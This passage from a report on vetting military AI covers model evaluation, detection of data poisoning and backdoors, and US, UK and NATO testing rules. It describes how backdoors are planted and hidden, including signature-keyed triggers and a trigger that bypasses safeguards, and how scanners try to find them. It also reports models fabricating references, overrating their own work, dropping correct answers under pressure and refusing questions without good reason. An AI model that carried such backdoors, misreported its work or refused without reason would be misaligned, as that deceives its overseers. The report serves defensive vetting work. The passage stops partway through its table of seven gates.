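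A language model may also answer differently when somebody rewords the question. Testers can put each question in several ways and count it as correct only if every answer is right. If a question is put in five ways, and a model answers each version correctly 90% of the time with independent errors, it will get all five versions right only 59% of the time. The 59% figure is more useful to a headquarters where many people will ask the same thing in their own words.

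A model may also have seen the test questions, or the documents behind them, during training. Li, Wang and colleagues gave models the opening of each scenario and checked whether they continued it with text close to the historical record. They also ran a check based on the probabilities a model assigns to words, which they could get only for models with public parameters. They discarded any scenario that failed. FitzGerald and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping their questions secret, but this also prevents most outsiders from checking whether the questions are good. US military staff and civil servants can ask for an audit.

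### Results on military and intelligence tasks

Multiple-choice tests avoid the grading problem but can be too easy. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, each with three possible answers. The best models scored about 95%, with a margin of error of about two points either way. In one published example, the wrong answers are that any civilian casualties make an attack illegal and that civilians have no protection at all, so a test-taker could find the right answer by picking the moderate one.

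Testers learn more about a model from an oral exam. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that the college gave four commercial models the exam that its own senior officers must pass. Three panels of teachers questioned each model by voice in February and March 2026, and all four models passed without access to the course materials. On a scale up to 4.33, Claude averaged 3.98, ChatGPT and Grok each averaged 3.38, and Gemini averaged 3.28.

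The follow-up questions exposed weaknesses that these grades don't show. ChatGPT described an outdated procurement process as current and invented a reference to the college's curriculum. Gemini graded itself A, A and A−, while the examiners gave it B, B and B+. All four models tended to back down when an examiner challenged them, so a tester should sometimes dispute a correct answer to see whether the model abandons it. Their answers also got worse as the sessions went on, but their voices became garbled too, so the voice software may have caused some of the decline. The eight examiners knew they were grading AI, which could have made them harsher or more lenient.

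Intelligence work depends more on drawing the right conclusion from documents. Solopova and colleagues collected 415 public reports on subjects such as conflicts, sanctions and cyber threats, and a language model wrote 5,525 questions and answers based on them. The researchers gave six openly available models 250 of the questions, each with the passages that contained the evidence, so the models did not have to search for it. GPT-5.4 scored the answers from 1 to 3, and those that scored 1 or 2 counted as flawed.

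Llama-3.3-70B, the best of the six, gave these results. The sample kept the full set's mix of question types, so the number of each type is estimated from that mix.

| Type of question | Questions (approximate) | Flawed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 172 | 28% |
| Comparative | 31 | 38% |
| Inferential | 36 | 47% |
| About risks | 11 | 70% |

"Flawed" includes minor problems, but about 9% of the answers contained serious fabrications even though the model had the right evidence. The figure for questions about risks is based on only about 11 questions, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 35% to over 90%. The reference answers also contained errors, and the analysts who checked the questions were the authors and their colleagues. None of the six models was a leading commercial one, so the percentages do not apply to the models on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The general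 pattern is still plausible, and it matters for cases like the Chinese ship, where the analyst needed a conclusion about what the cargo was for as well as facts about the manifest.

A model can also refuse to answer even when it has enough evidence. Two of the smaller models in this study refused 14% and 18% of the questions, mostly without good reason. In the *WARBENCH* scenarios, refusals seemed to depend on the subject. The three commercial models all refused scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused those from the former Soviet Union, which were just as violent. Refusals like these do not show that a model will decline to answer when its information is poor.

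Li, Wang and colleagues tested that situation more directly. They gave nine models 136 scenarios based on wars since 1945 and scored the resulting plans from 0 to 1. They then removed part of the information or replaced it with contradictory reports. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 with complete information, 0.74 with 40% missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. With 40% contradictory information, it scored 0.48. The models generally did not ask for clarification or become more cautious, and often based their plans on whatever simple facts remained, such as troop numbers.

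Human officers would also plan worse with less information, so some of this drop is not brittleness. A fair comparison would give officers the same scenarios. There are other reasons to be cautious about the exact scores. Three of the nine models also served as judges, and the paper dates all its tests to January and February 2026, although one of the models it lists, GPT-5.4, came out in March.

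Small tests can also make two models look equal. FitzGerald and colleagues report that their company's model matches or beats GPT-5 on most of their military tests. On 142 questions about cyber operations, with both models set to medium reasoning, it made an estimated 39% more errors than GPT-5. The standard error was 56 percentage points, so the difference was not statistically significant. The company called the result a tie, but the test was too small to show whether the models were equally good.

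An armed force should test a model on writing intelligence reports before using it for that task. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) tests models on a cyber threat analyst's work, from sorting incoming reports to searching for details and drafting. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, describes a three-stage test of this kind. The models produced usable structured drafts in the early stages, but analysts would not accept any model's reports on complex attacks. The survey adds that multiple-choice scores could not have predicted this.

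### What testing cannot establish

Testers can try only the conditions they think of. The 299 clean trials put an upper bound on the failure rate only under the conditions tested, and a war may bring others. Boyce and colleagues mention a War College exercise in which a generative AI system never directed planners' attention to Taiwan, which was critical to the problem, because the scenario's training data didn't cover it. Graders can easily overlook such omissions, because every sentence the system wrote may be correct.

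Simulators can produce thousands of trials cheaply, but they contain their makers' assumptions. If the engineers who built the gearbox simulator believed that cold oil hardly affects vibration, the model will do well in the simulated Arctic even if it would fail in the real one. The danger is greatest when the simulator also supplied training data, because the model will have learned the same assumptions.

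Language-model tests have a similar weakness when models write the questions. Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, built a defence test from 1,200 passages that they kept out of their own model's training data, a sensible precaution against memorising. But the same automatic process wrote the training and test questions, so a good score may partly reflect familiarity with a style of question that analysts under pressure will not use.

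The formula 3 ÷ n is also valid only if the trials are independent, and in practice they often aren't. Suppose a drone takes ten pictures on each of 30 flights, and the model either recognises the vehicle in all ten pictures from a flight or in none. The testers have 300 pictures but only 30 independent trials, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%, not 1%. The War College's comparison of its four models has a milder form of this problem. Its statistical test used 13 to 16 scores per model, but these came from only three panels, each of which gave several scores for the same performance. Claude's lead may well be real, since every panel ranked it highest, but the evidence is weaker than the published significance level suggests.

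The squadron could make the same mistake with its 29 desert faults. If 20 of them came from one badly made batch of gears, they probably produced similar readings, so a model that recognises one would recognise nearly all of them. The model could pass the test and still miss most of the faults that sand causes.

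## Checking data and models for poisoning

A squadron could test the accuracy of the hypothetical gearbox model extensively and still miss the backdoor that 50 poisoned records created. If the rare vibration pattern that triggers the backdoor also occurs by chance in one in a million unpoisoned records, a trial with 58,000 records, the number needed for the desert test, would have about a 6% chance of including the pattern at all. Even if the pattern did appear, the single error it caused would look like an ordinary miss.

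Guessing the trigger is not practical either. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10²⁵ possible five-token phrases. Testers who tried a million a second would need about 300 billion years to try them all. A vetting team therefore needs other evidence, and can start by checking where the data came from.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and cyber agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published advice on protecting training data. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends using trusted sources, controlling who can access the data, and keeping a signed record of every change. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors and owners of national security systems to read the advice, but does not require them to follow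 it.

When a mechanic enters an inspection record in the invented gearbox archive, the software could compute its hash, a short code that changes if the record does. It would then combine the hash with the mechanic's secret key to make a digital signature, which anyone with the matching public key could check. The record would go into an append-only ledger, where people can add entries but cannot alter old ones. If a clerk later corrected an oil temperature, the correction would become a new entry with the clerk's own signature. Before each training run, the developers would check the database's certificate. If the check failed, they would stop the training and audit the whole database.

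A valid signature shows whose key was used to sign a record and that the record hasn't changed since, but not that the record was true. A saboteur with a legitimate login, or a thief with a stolen key, can sign false records that will pass the check every year.

The NSA tells organisations to look for malicious or inaccurate material before they sign a dataset. It also suggests that buyers ask suppliers of data and models for a formal certificate that their products are free from "known compromised data". The word "known" makes the certificate much weaker, because a supplier who has barely checked can honestly provide one. Evidence of how the supplier filtered the data would be more useful.

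Logs of who supplied the data are most useful after somebody finds a bad record. The squadron can then list everything else that the same person or contractor supplied, examine it, and retrain the model without it. If there is no log, the squadron cannot tell which other records came from that source and has to treat the whole archive as suspect.

Material crawled from the web has no trusted original to sign, so NSA suggests accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. This would stop someone who bought one expired domain, but it might not stop the Pravda network, which has 150 domains. The agency advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they cannot check it properly. An armed force that buys a commercial language model cannot do that checking itself and has to rely on the company.

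### Screening the records

The next step is to look for suspicious records. The simplest programs flag unusual values, such as an impossible oil temperature. They would miss the saboteur's 50 records because only the combination of readings and label is odd. The readings are normal for a failing gearbox, and "healthy" is the most common label in the archive.

To find odd combinations, developers can train a model on part of the archive, use it to score the rest, and recheck the "healthy" records with high scores. With the same illustrative error rates as before (90% detection and 5% false alarms), the model would flag about 45 of the 50 poisoned records and nearly 2,500 genuine ones. Rechecking them may be difficult because the squadron may already have scrapped the gearboxes.

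The poisoned records can also make this method fail. If the developers split the archive at random into five parts, train on four and score the fifth, about 40 of the poisoned records will be in the four training parts. The model may learn the saboteur's exception from them and give the other ten low scores. Leaving out one supplier at a time is better, because a model trained without any of the saboteur's records cannot learn the exception from them. But the developers can do this only if they know who supplied each record, and a saboteur with several logins could still get around it.

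Other tools examine the long list of internal numbers that a trained network computes from each record before it answers. Spectral methods take all the records labelled "healthy", find the direction in which their lists vary most, and rank the records by how far they lie along it. Poisoned records may stand out because the network has to process them differently, detecting the warning signs of a fault and then cancelling their effect. The developers delete the most extreme records and retrain the network.

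Genuine records from a small group can stand out too. If the most extreme "healthy" records come from desert bases, deleting them will make the model more brittle without removing any poison. Someone has to review the records the program flags before they are deleted.

A careful attacker makes poisoned records resemble valid ones. In clean-label poisoning, for example, the labels are correct. The NSA acknowledges that edits are harder to defend against when they look valid to human reviewers but affect what a machine learns. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which simple anomaly detection failed to stop poisoning of the human preference ratings that developers use to fine-tune language models.

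A model's internal numbers can also be misleading. According to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), adding a trigger to a harmful request made the tested language models' internal numbers resemble those for a harmless request. A filter that looks for internal signs of harm could therefore let the request through. The finding is about requests to a finished model, not training records, but a tool that uses internal numbers to screen training records could have the same problem.

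Two other pieces of NSA's advice are doubtful for backdoors. The agency suggests adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, which should help against general degradation, but the later 250-document study suggests that this does little against a backdoor. NSA also says that a gradual change in performance probably means the data has drifted, while an abrupt one more likely means an attack. But a squadron's move to the Arctic would cause an abrupt change without an attack, and a dormant backdoor causes no change.

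### Searching a finished model for a trigger

Buyers often receive a model without its training data, so they can inspect only the model. In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced a programme on this problem called TrojAI. Reese and colleagues, who wrote the programme's final report, call a backdoor a "Trojan".

TrojAI held a series of contests. Government and laboratory testers trained many models, some clean and some with backdoors. Research teams wrote programs to tell the two kinds apart. The testers then ran these programs on models the teams had not seen, and two approaches did best.

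The first, weight analysis, looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters. It is fast and does not require running the model, but it works best on small models and when the inspector has a reference set of similar models for comparison. A squadron with one gearbox model has no such set. For that situation, one of TrojAI's more successful methods trained several "student" models to imitate the suspect model and tested for discrepancies between the students and the original.

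The second approach reconstructs the trigger. For an image classifier, an inspector picks one possible answer, such as "truck", and collects clean pictures of other things. A program places a random patch on every picture and adjusts the patch step by step to make the model answer "truck" more often. It then repeats the search for every other answer. If a tiny patch makes the model label almost everything a truck, while every other answer needs a large patch, the model probably has a backdoor. This method requires far more computation than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably more successful, especially as models grew.

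The results are AUC scores. AUC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the best result in each of the 17 contests with listed scores for trigger reconstruction.

| Type of model | Contests | Best AUC in each contest |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.86–0.93 |
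| Text processing | 5 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Finding objects in images | 2 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Agents in a simple game | 2 | 1.00 |
| Android app analysis | 1 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic analysis | 1 | 0.71 |
| Language models | 1 | 1.00 |

These high scores probably overstate how well the programs would work on a real attacker's model. The teams had example models for each contest and tuned their programs heavily to them. Detectors easily overfitted to one contest's characteristics, and many were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate used to train a model. A program that worked on images often failed on text until the team substantially reworked it. Trigger reconstruction also relies on the trigger being small and consistent, which a natural scene or an abstract idea may not be.

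The perfect score on language models needs particular caution because the contest included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. Testers later tried the four top-scoring detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and in the worst case the detector did about as well as guessing. In the same kind of trial on question-answering models, AUC fell only slightly, so less reliable backdoors aren't always much harder to find.

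The programme also kept finding what it calls natural trojans, which are shortcuts that clean models learn by accident. A detector could easily mistake a network's reliance on the background clutter in the MSTAR images for sabotage. Even if nobody had tampered with the network, an enemy who discovered this weakness could use it. The buyer should not deploy the network as it is, whether the shortcut was planted or learned by accident.

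When a program reconstructs a trigger, a person still has to recognise it. In a separate competition in 2024, researchers tried to recover 16 triggers from one image classifier in a form that people could understand. The second-placed method, from a TrojAI tester, turned each recovered trigger into a picture. Of 100 people who chose from eight options, 82% recognised a smiley face and 92% a clownfish. Only 5% recognised a texture of elephant skin, fewer than would be expected from guessing, and the program captioned it as a plate of food with bananas.

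### Scanners for language models

Patches have no direct equivalent in text, because a program cannot adjust a word by a tiny amount. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that relies on three characteristics of backdoored language models.

First, these models memorise their poisoned examples unusually well. If an inspector prompts a model with only the special markers that normally frame a conversation, it may output parts of the data used to train the backdoor. According to *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the research paper behind the scanner, this can yield complete poisoned examples, including the trigger, the prompt and the intended output. Second, when a prompt contains the trigger, the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the other words, and its next words become much more predictable. Third, part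 of a trigger may be enough to activate the backdoor. In some models a single token was enough, which reduces the search from 10²⁵ phrases to about 100,000 tokens.

The scanner gets the model to print memorised text, cuts this text into short strings, and scores each string by how strongly it produces the other signs of a backdoor. It then gives the inspector a ranked list of possible triggers. The inspector does not need to know what the backdoor does or train the model further.

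Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, in which its researchers had planted backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed output and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%.

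The scanner needs the model's files, so the Pentagon could not use it on a commercial model available only through a company's interface. It also works less well on backdoors whose output varies, such as one that makes a model write insecure code or slant its intelligence summaries.

Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers such as the year being 2028, which a prompt can convey in many ways. They already knew what the backdoor did and searched only for what triggered it. Their methods worked on toy examples but, even with this advantage, failed in more realistic settings.

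A method for detecting backdoors can be useful even if it doesn't find the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method on a model whose safeguards fail when a request appears between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method identified a group of prompts about playing an archaic character, which would help an investigator decide where to look. It never found the lines themselves, and none of the prompts it produced set off the backdoor.

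### How many flagged models have a backdoor

A scanner with good error rates can still produce mostly false alarms, for the same reason that the gearbox model does. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. (All three figures are invented.) Among 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models. The share of flagged models that really have a backdoor is

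90 ÷ (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%.

An officer who rejected every flagged model would discard about 55 good ones for each bad one. For even half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%. To show that a scanner is that reliable, testers would have to run it on about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm, far more than the 13 in the Microsoft test.

TrojAI's scores don't show this problem, because AUC does not depend on how common backdoors are. In one TrojAI collection of image classifiers, 144 of the 288 models had a backdoor.

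The result changes if the buyer already has a reason for suspicion:

| Share of models with a backdoor | Flagged models with one | Passed models with one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 5 | 82% | 2.6% |

Scanning is much more informative for a model from an unknown publisher than for one with a well-documented history. Nobody knows the true share of poisoned models in either group, so an officer should calculate the result for several possible shares.

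A second scanner can help too. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent, about 24% of the models that both scanners flag will have a backdoor. In practice, their mistakes may not be independent, because both may react to the same natural trojan. Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining those from one team, but the benefit varied on models held back for a final check.

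A buyer could also try to repair a flagged model without first confirming that it is poisoned. This is risky if most flagged models are clean, because repair can make a clean model less accurate. In TrojAI's tests on image classifiers, simple pruning, which removes some of a network's parameters, left 24% of attacks working and cut the accuracy of clean models to 51%. A method that its developers had trained on hundreds of similar classifiers left 7% of attacks working, and clean models were 98% accurate after repair.

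For language models, *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) proposes weakening a hidden backdoor by planting a second, known one and then training the model to ignore it. This also weakens the hidden backdoor because the two tend to gather in the same part of the model's internal representations. The method cut average attack success to 4.4% in the paper's tests. But a buyer who never learns the hidden backdoor's trigger cannot measure how much of it remains in their own model, and Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem.

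### Votes that a few records cannot change

Developers who train their own model can limit the effect of poisoned records without finding them. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data into separate slices, train one model on each and combine the models' predictions by vote. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) explains that a hash of each record determines its slice, so adding a record does not move any of the others. One added record can therefore change the vote of at most one model.

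Suppose the developers of the invented gearbox model train 51 models this way. For one gearbox, 41 vote "faulty" and 10 vote "healthy". If a saboteur had added 15 records, the worst they could do is turn 15 votes, and the result would still be "faulty" by 26 to 25. Sixteen records could reverse it. With an odd number of models and two possible answers, the number of added records that a result can withstand is

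(winning votes − losing votes) ÷ 2, rounded down.

Here that is 31 ÷ 2 = 15.5, rounded down to 15. The same limit applies to deleted records. An altered record counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one slice and the new version may enter another, so the result is safe against only seven alterations.

This mathematical guarantee holds however the poison is designed. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not have fooled models trained without poisoned data. The guarantee means only that 15 added records could not have changed the vote, which may still be wrong. The number of records also varies from case to case, and a gearbox with a vote of 27 to 24 is safe against just one.

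Even a unanimous vote is guaranteed against only 25 added records (51 ÷ 2, rounded down), so the guarantee doesn't cover the saboteur's 50. The 51 models might well resist the attack anyway, because each slice would get about one poisoned record on average, and one record is unlikely to change a model much. To guarantee the result of a unanimous vote against 50 added records, the developers would need at least 101 models.

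Splitting the data among more models leaves less for each, which reduces accuracy. With 50,000 records and 51 models, each model learns from about 980 records, of which only about ten show a fault. Accuracy falls most in rare conditions. Only 25 of the archive's 500 faults come from deserts, so at least 26 of the 51 models, a majority, have no desert faults in their training data. A squadron that used this defence against poisoning could therefore end up with a model that is useless in the desert.

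The strength of the guarantee also depends on how much data the task needs. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that even small models learn easily, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images. On CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs, they could certify at least half against only nine, which does not rule out the earlier backdoor attack on those photographs, since it used 50 or more.

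*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each record to train several models, according to a fixed plan. There may be little room for further improvement. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture* paper argues that, if its conjecture is right, voting already comes within a constant factor of the best protection any method could give.

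Training 51 models on small slices of the data need not take much more computation than training one on all of it, but using them does, because every gearbox record has to go through all 51. That is practical for a small maintenance model but hardly for a large language model, which also writes free text that is difficult to combine by voting.

The slices must also be truly separate. If all 51 models start from the same downloaded model, a backdoor in that model can reach all of them, and the guarantee no longer holds.

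### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Voting helps developers who train the models themselves. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that when a customer hires an outsider to do the training, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

Their first construction uses a digital signature, the same tool used to protect genuine records from tampering. A dishonest contractor could add a hidden check to the gearbox model that treats the last digits of the sensor readings as a signature on the rest of the record. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the contractor wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. Without the secret key, nobody can find even one record on which this model and one without the check differ, so the two will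 get the same score on any test. Even someone who obtained a few records with valid signatures could not make new ones without the key.

This guarantee applies to testers who can only submit records and read the answers. A buyer who could examine the model's code might notice the check. The second construction is hidden even from a buyer who has the complete model and its training data. The trainer uses the agreed data and method but replaces the random numbers at the start of training with numbers that look random but conceal a key.

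The proof assumes that nobody can efficiently solve certain mathematical problems, such as those about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), on which some modern encryption also depends. The stronger result covers two fairly simple kinds of model, and the paper leaves open whether it extends to other popular training methods. The proof also requires a dishonest trainer, and a saboteur who can only add records to an archive does not control the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors made by poisoning data would probably not meet the proof's standard of undetectability, because spectral methods can find traces of them. Even with these limits, the result means that a buyer with reason to distrust a model's trainer cannot rely on a clean scan to rule out a backdoor.

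A buyer can still prevent or disrupt such a backdoor. The trainer could supply a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed program correctly, using random numbers the buyer chose. This takes much more computation than the training alone, and it works only when the buyer can specify the whole procedure, which an armed force that hires a contractor for its expertise usually can't do. Some further training on clean data takes less computation, but the signature backdoor can survive it.

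The buyer can also add random noise to every input, which may destroy the trigger. In the gearbox example, rounding each reading would have a similar effect because it removes the last digits, and it would barely change a normal diagnosis. But the buyer has to know roughly how large a change the trigger makes. A contractor who knows how the squadron rounds its readings can hide the signature in larger digits, which the squadron cannot round away without losing the signs of a failing gear.

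## Who vets military AI, and what a vetting procedure would contain

Someone has to insist on these checks and have the authority to stop a deployment that fails them. In the United States, who does this depends on how the armed forces acquired the system and what kind of AI it uses. A chatbot may therefore get less testing than the hypothetical gearbox model, even if its mistakes could do more damage.

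### What the American testing rules cover

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* took effect on 9 December 2024. It governs operational testing, in which people independent of the developer check whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. The manual binds the armed services and defence agencies, and it covers more than weapons. It defines an AI-enabled system to include any software or tool that runs even partly on AI, so a purchased gearbox model should count.

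Under the manual, the programme manager (the official in charge of buying a system) must give testers access to the training data and the model's technical details. The developers may share one test set with the testers, but there must also be an independent set that the developers never see, with some examples unlike the training data. The test strategy must include a data card, which does the same job as a datasheet, and a plan for noticing changes that require new tests. Once the system is in service, testers must support ways of returning to an earlier version if it starts to perform badly.

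A squadron that followed the manual would catch many of the faults described so far. But the manual covers systems that come through the Pentagon's formal acquisition process and a few special routes, so a model written by an agency's own analysts might fall outside it. One clause also refers to AI that enables "autonomous decision-making", and a programme manager under time pressure could argue that this doesn't describe a model that only advises mechanics.

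The manual's largest omission is generative AI, which it excludes until testing procedures mature. The commercial chatbots on GenAI.mil therefore fall outside the Pentagon's main rules on operational testing of AI. The manual still lists hallucination among the problems that test plans should allow for.

The manual also treats poisoning unevenly. Courtney (2026), a US Navy engineering officer, criticises it in the conference paper *The AI Acquisition Nexus* for not making attacks by a red team (testers who play the enemy) a formal stage in testing a model. That is slightly unfair, because the manual says that live-fire testing must include data poisoning and that other test plans must take it into account. But live-fire testing examines how well equipment and crews survive an attack, and maintenance software would not normally go through it, so for the gearbox model the manual requires little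 more on poisoning than an entry in the test plan.

The manual's parent instruction, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), is binding, but the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers tests during development, is only guidance. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* listed both in mid-2026, and Courtney treated the manual as current policy in April, so all three appear to be current. According to Jamison's *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (2026), a newer manual covers cyber testing during the development of all the department's systems.

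Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, does not cover decision-support systems. They want the Pentagon to update it so that one named person in the chain of command is accountable whenever AI recommends a target or the use of lethal force. Their proposal would not cover the gearbox model, because it recommends neither.

### Cuts to the independent test office

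The manual came from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees weapons testing independently of the services that buy the weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office. He said it did redundant work the law did not require and slowed the delivery of good systems to troops. Former senior officials replied that the Pentagon risked losing independent oversight (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* gives both views).

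GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. Its oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, and staff cuts were one of several reasons. Remaining staff told GAO they had to take on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields. They thought this raised the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. GAO agrees that the cuts reduced the office's capacity, but adds that the reorganisation streamlined some processes.

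The office sees little of the Pentagon's fast-track buying. In February 2026, its list included 15 of about 110 fast-track efforts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's staff worried that the services could choose the fast route to avoid some tests.

All these figures concern weapon programmes, and the office probably would not have overseen a gearbox model even before the cuts. The programme manager and the service's own operational test agency do that. The cuts matter for such systems mainly because the office also writes the AI testing rules. It still has to write the missing procedures for generative AI, with about half as many civilian posts as before.

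### The January 2026 strategy and Congress

The Pentagon has called itself the Department of War since late 2025. Its strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, signed by Hegseth, lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate (Department of War, 2026). The memorandum creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board can't waive operational testing of major weapons, because Congress requires it. But much of the AI manual is only department policy, and the board could probably waive those parts for a particular system.

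The memorandum also requires the department to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. Courtney reports that all three services routinely take three to six months or longer just to authorise software for their networks. Officials must report monthly on how quickly the main AI projects deploy, and must measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions. The memorandum does not require them to measure how often the systems are wrong. The closest it comes is a set of benchmarks for "model objectivity", which it presents as a remedy for ideological bias.

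The testing rules remain in force, though officials must bring existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which Hegseth said the department now treats obstacles such as test requirements as operational risks. An official who insists on a long test therefore has to justify the delay.

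Congress has moved in the opposite direction. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, three weeks before the memorandum. According to Courtney's summary, section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to write a policy on the security of AI throughout its life, including protection against tampering and attacks through suppliers. Section 1513 requires a security framework that builds on existing cybersecurity rules, including those for contractors. Section 1533 requires a team to develop common standards for assessing AI models by June 2027.

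These sections order the Pentagon to write rules, but programme managers have nothing new to comply with until those rules exist. By June 2027, the Pentagon could already have adopted several generations of chatbots under the 30-day target. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to fund more testing before the framework is ready, at least for systems that influence the use of force.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a related research programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). It wants a red team that can try attacks, including poisoning, on military systems in realistic trials, which could show which attacks work outside a laboratory. But SABER covers battlefield systems and, as a research programme, places no duty on buyers of maintenance software or chatbots.

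### Britain and NATO

British policy has a wider scope. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to AI throughout defence, whether or not it is part of a weapon. It requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and it requires more senior approval for riskier projects. Its directive is mandatory within the ministry, but it is not an act of Parliament, so the ministry could change it without a vote.

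NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits members to principles of responsible use, including reliability. It does not set a pass mark or create a body that could stop a member from deploying a system.

| Rule | Force | Purchased gearbox model | Commercial chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Manual 5000.101 | Binding policy, open to waivers | Probably covered | Excluded |
| US guidebook on AI testing | Guidance | Advice only | Advice only |
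| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding policy | Not covered | Not covered |
| US act, sections 1512 and 1513 | Law telling the Pentagon to write security rules | Depends on those rules | Depends on those rules |
| US act, section 1533 | Law, with standards due in June 2027 | Depends on the standards | Depends on the standards |
| UK JSP 936 | Binding policy | Covered | Covered |
| NATO strategy | Political commitment | Principles only | Principles only |

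### Sorting systems by what a failure would do

The procedure below combines published rules and proposals, and does not describe any particular armed force's practice. The first step is to estimate how much harm a system's mistakes could do, because that should determine how much evidence a commander needs.

Courtney proposes something similar, with three levels. Chatbots and document summaries would get an automated check within 72 hours. Predictive maintenance and intelligence aids that one service had already certified would get a 15-day review before another service used them. Autonomous weapons, targeting and other safety-critical systems would go through the full testing process.

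The trouble is that he sorts mostly by type of product. A general-purpose chatbot would get the lightest check, yet armed personnel headed towards a Chinese ship because of an answer from one. He puts intelligence aids a level higher, but an analyst can turn a chatbot into one by typing a different question. The gearbox model would get a mid-level check, although a fault it missed could kill a crew.

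An assessor should sort uses of a model into low, middle and high risk groups. For each use, the assessor would write down the worst plausible mistake and who could catch it. The assessor should also consider how many units rely on the same model, because they would all share its mistakes. A use belongs in the low group if mistakes would mainly waste time, and in the high group if a mistake could kill people or start a crisis before anyone noticed. Everything else goes in the middle group.

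The Pentagon already has a standard for judging hazards, MIL-STD-882. It requires engineers to eliminate hazards where they can and reduce the rest, and it defines what level of risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West cite it as an example of the safety practice that AI developers have neglected. The procedure below follows Khlaaf and Myers West's view that technical experts should not decide what risk is acceptable, so testers report results, and a commander accountable for the consequences accepts or refuses the remaining risk.

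### Seven gates

| Gate | Evidence | Who decides | What stops deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Consequence | Intended use, worst plausible mistake, who could catch it | Commander of the unit at risk | Nobody can define the use |
| 2. Data record | Sources, dates, labels, known gaps, history of changes | Programme manager, after testers check a sample | A gap in conditions the unit will meet, with no matching limit on use |
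| 3. Independent test | Results for each condition, on data the developers have not seen | Service's test agency | A result below the pass mark |
| 4. Poisoning check | Who supplied the data and model, results of screening and scans | Security team independent of the developer | Suspicious records or behaviour that nobody can explain |
| 5. Limited use | Results beside existing checks, with no reliance on the system | Commander | More serious errors than the tests predicted |
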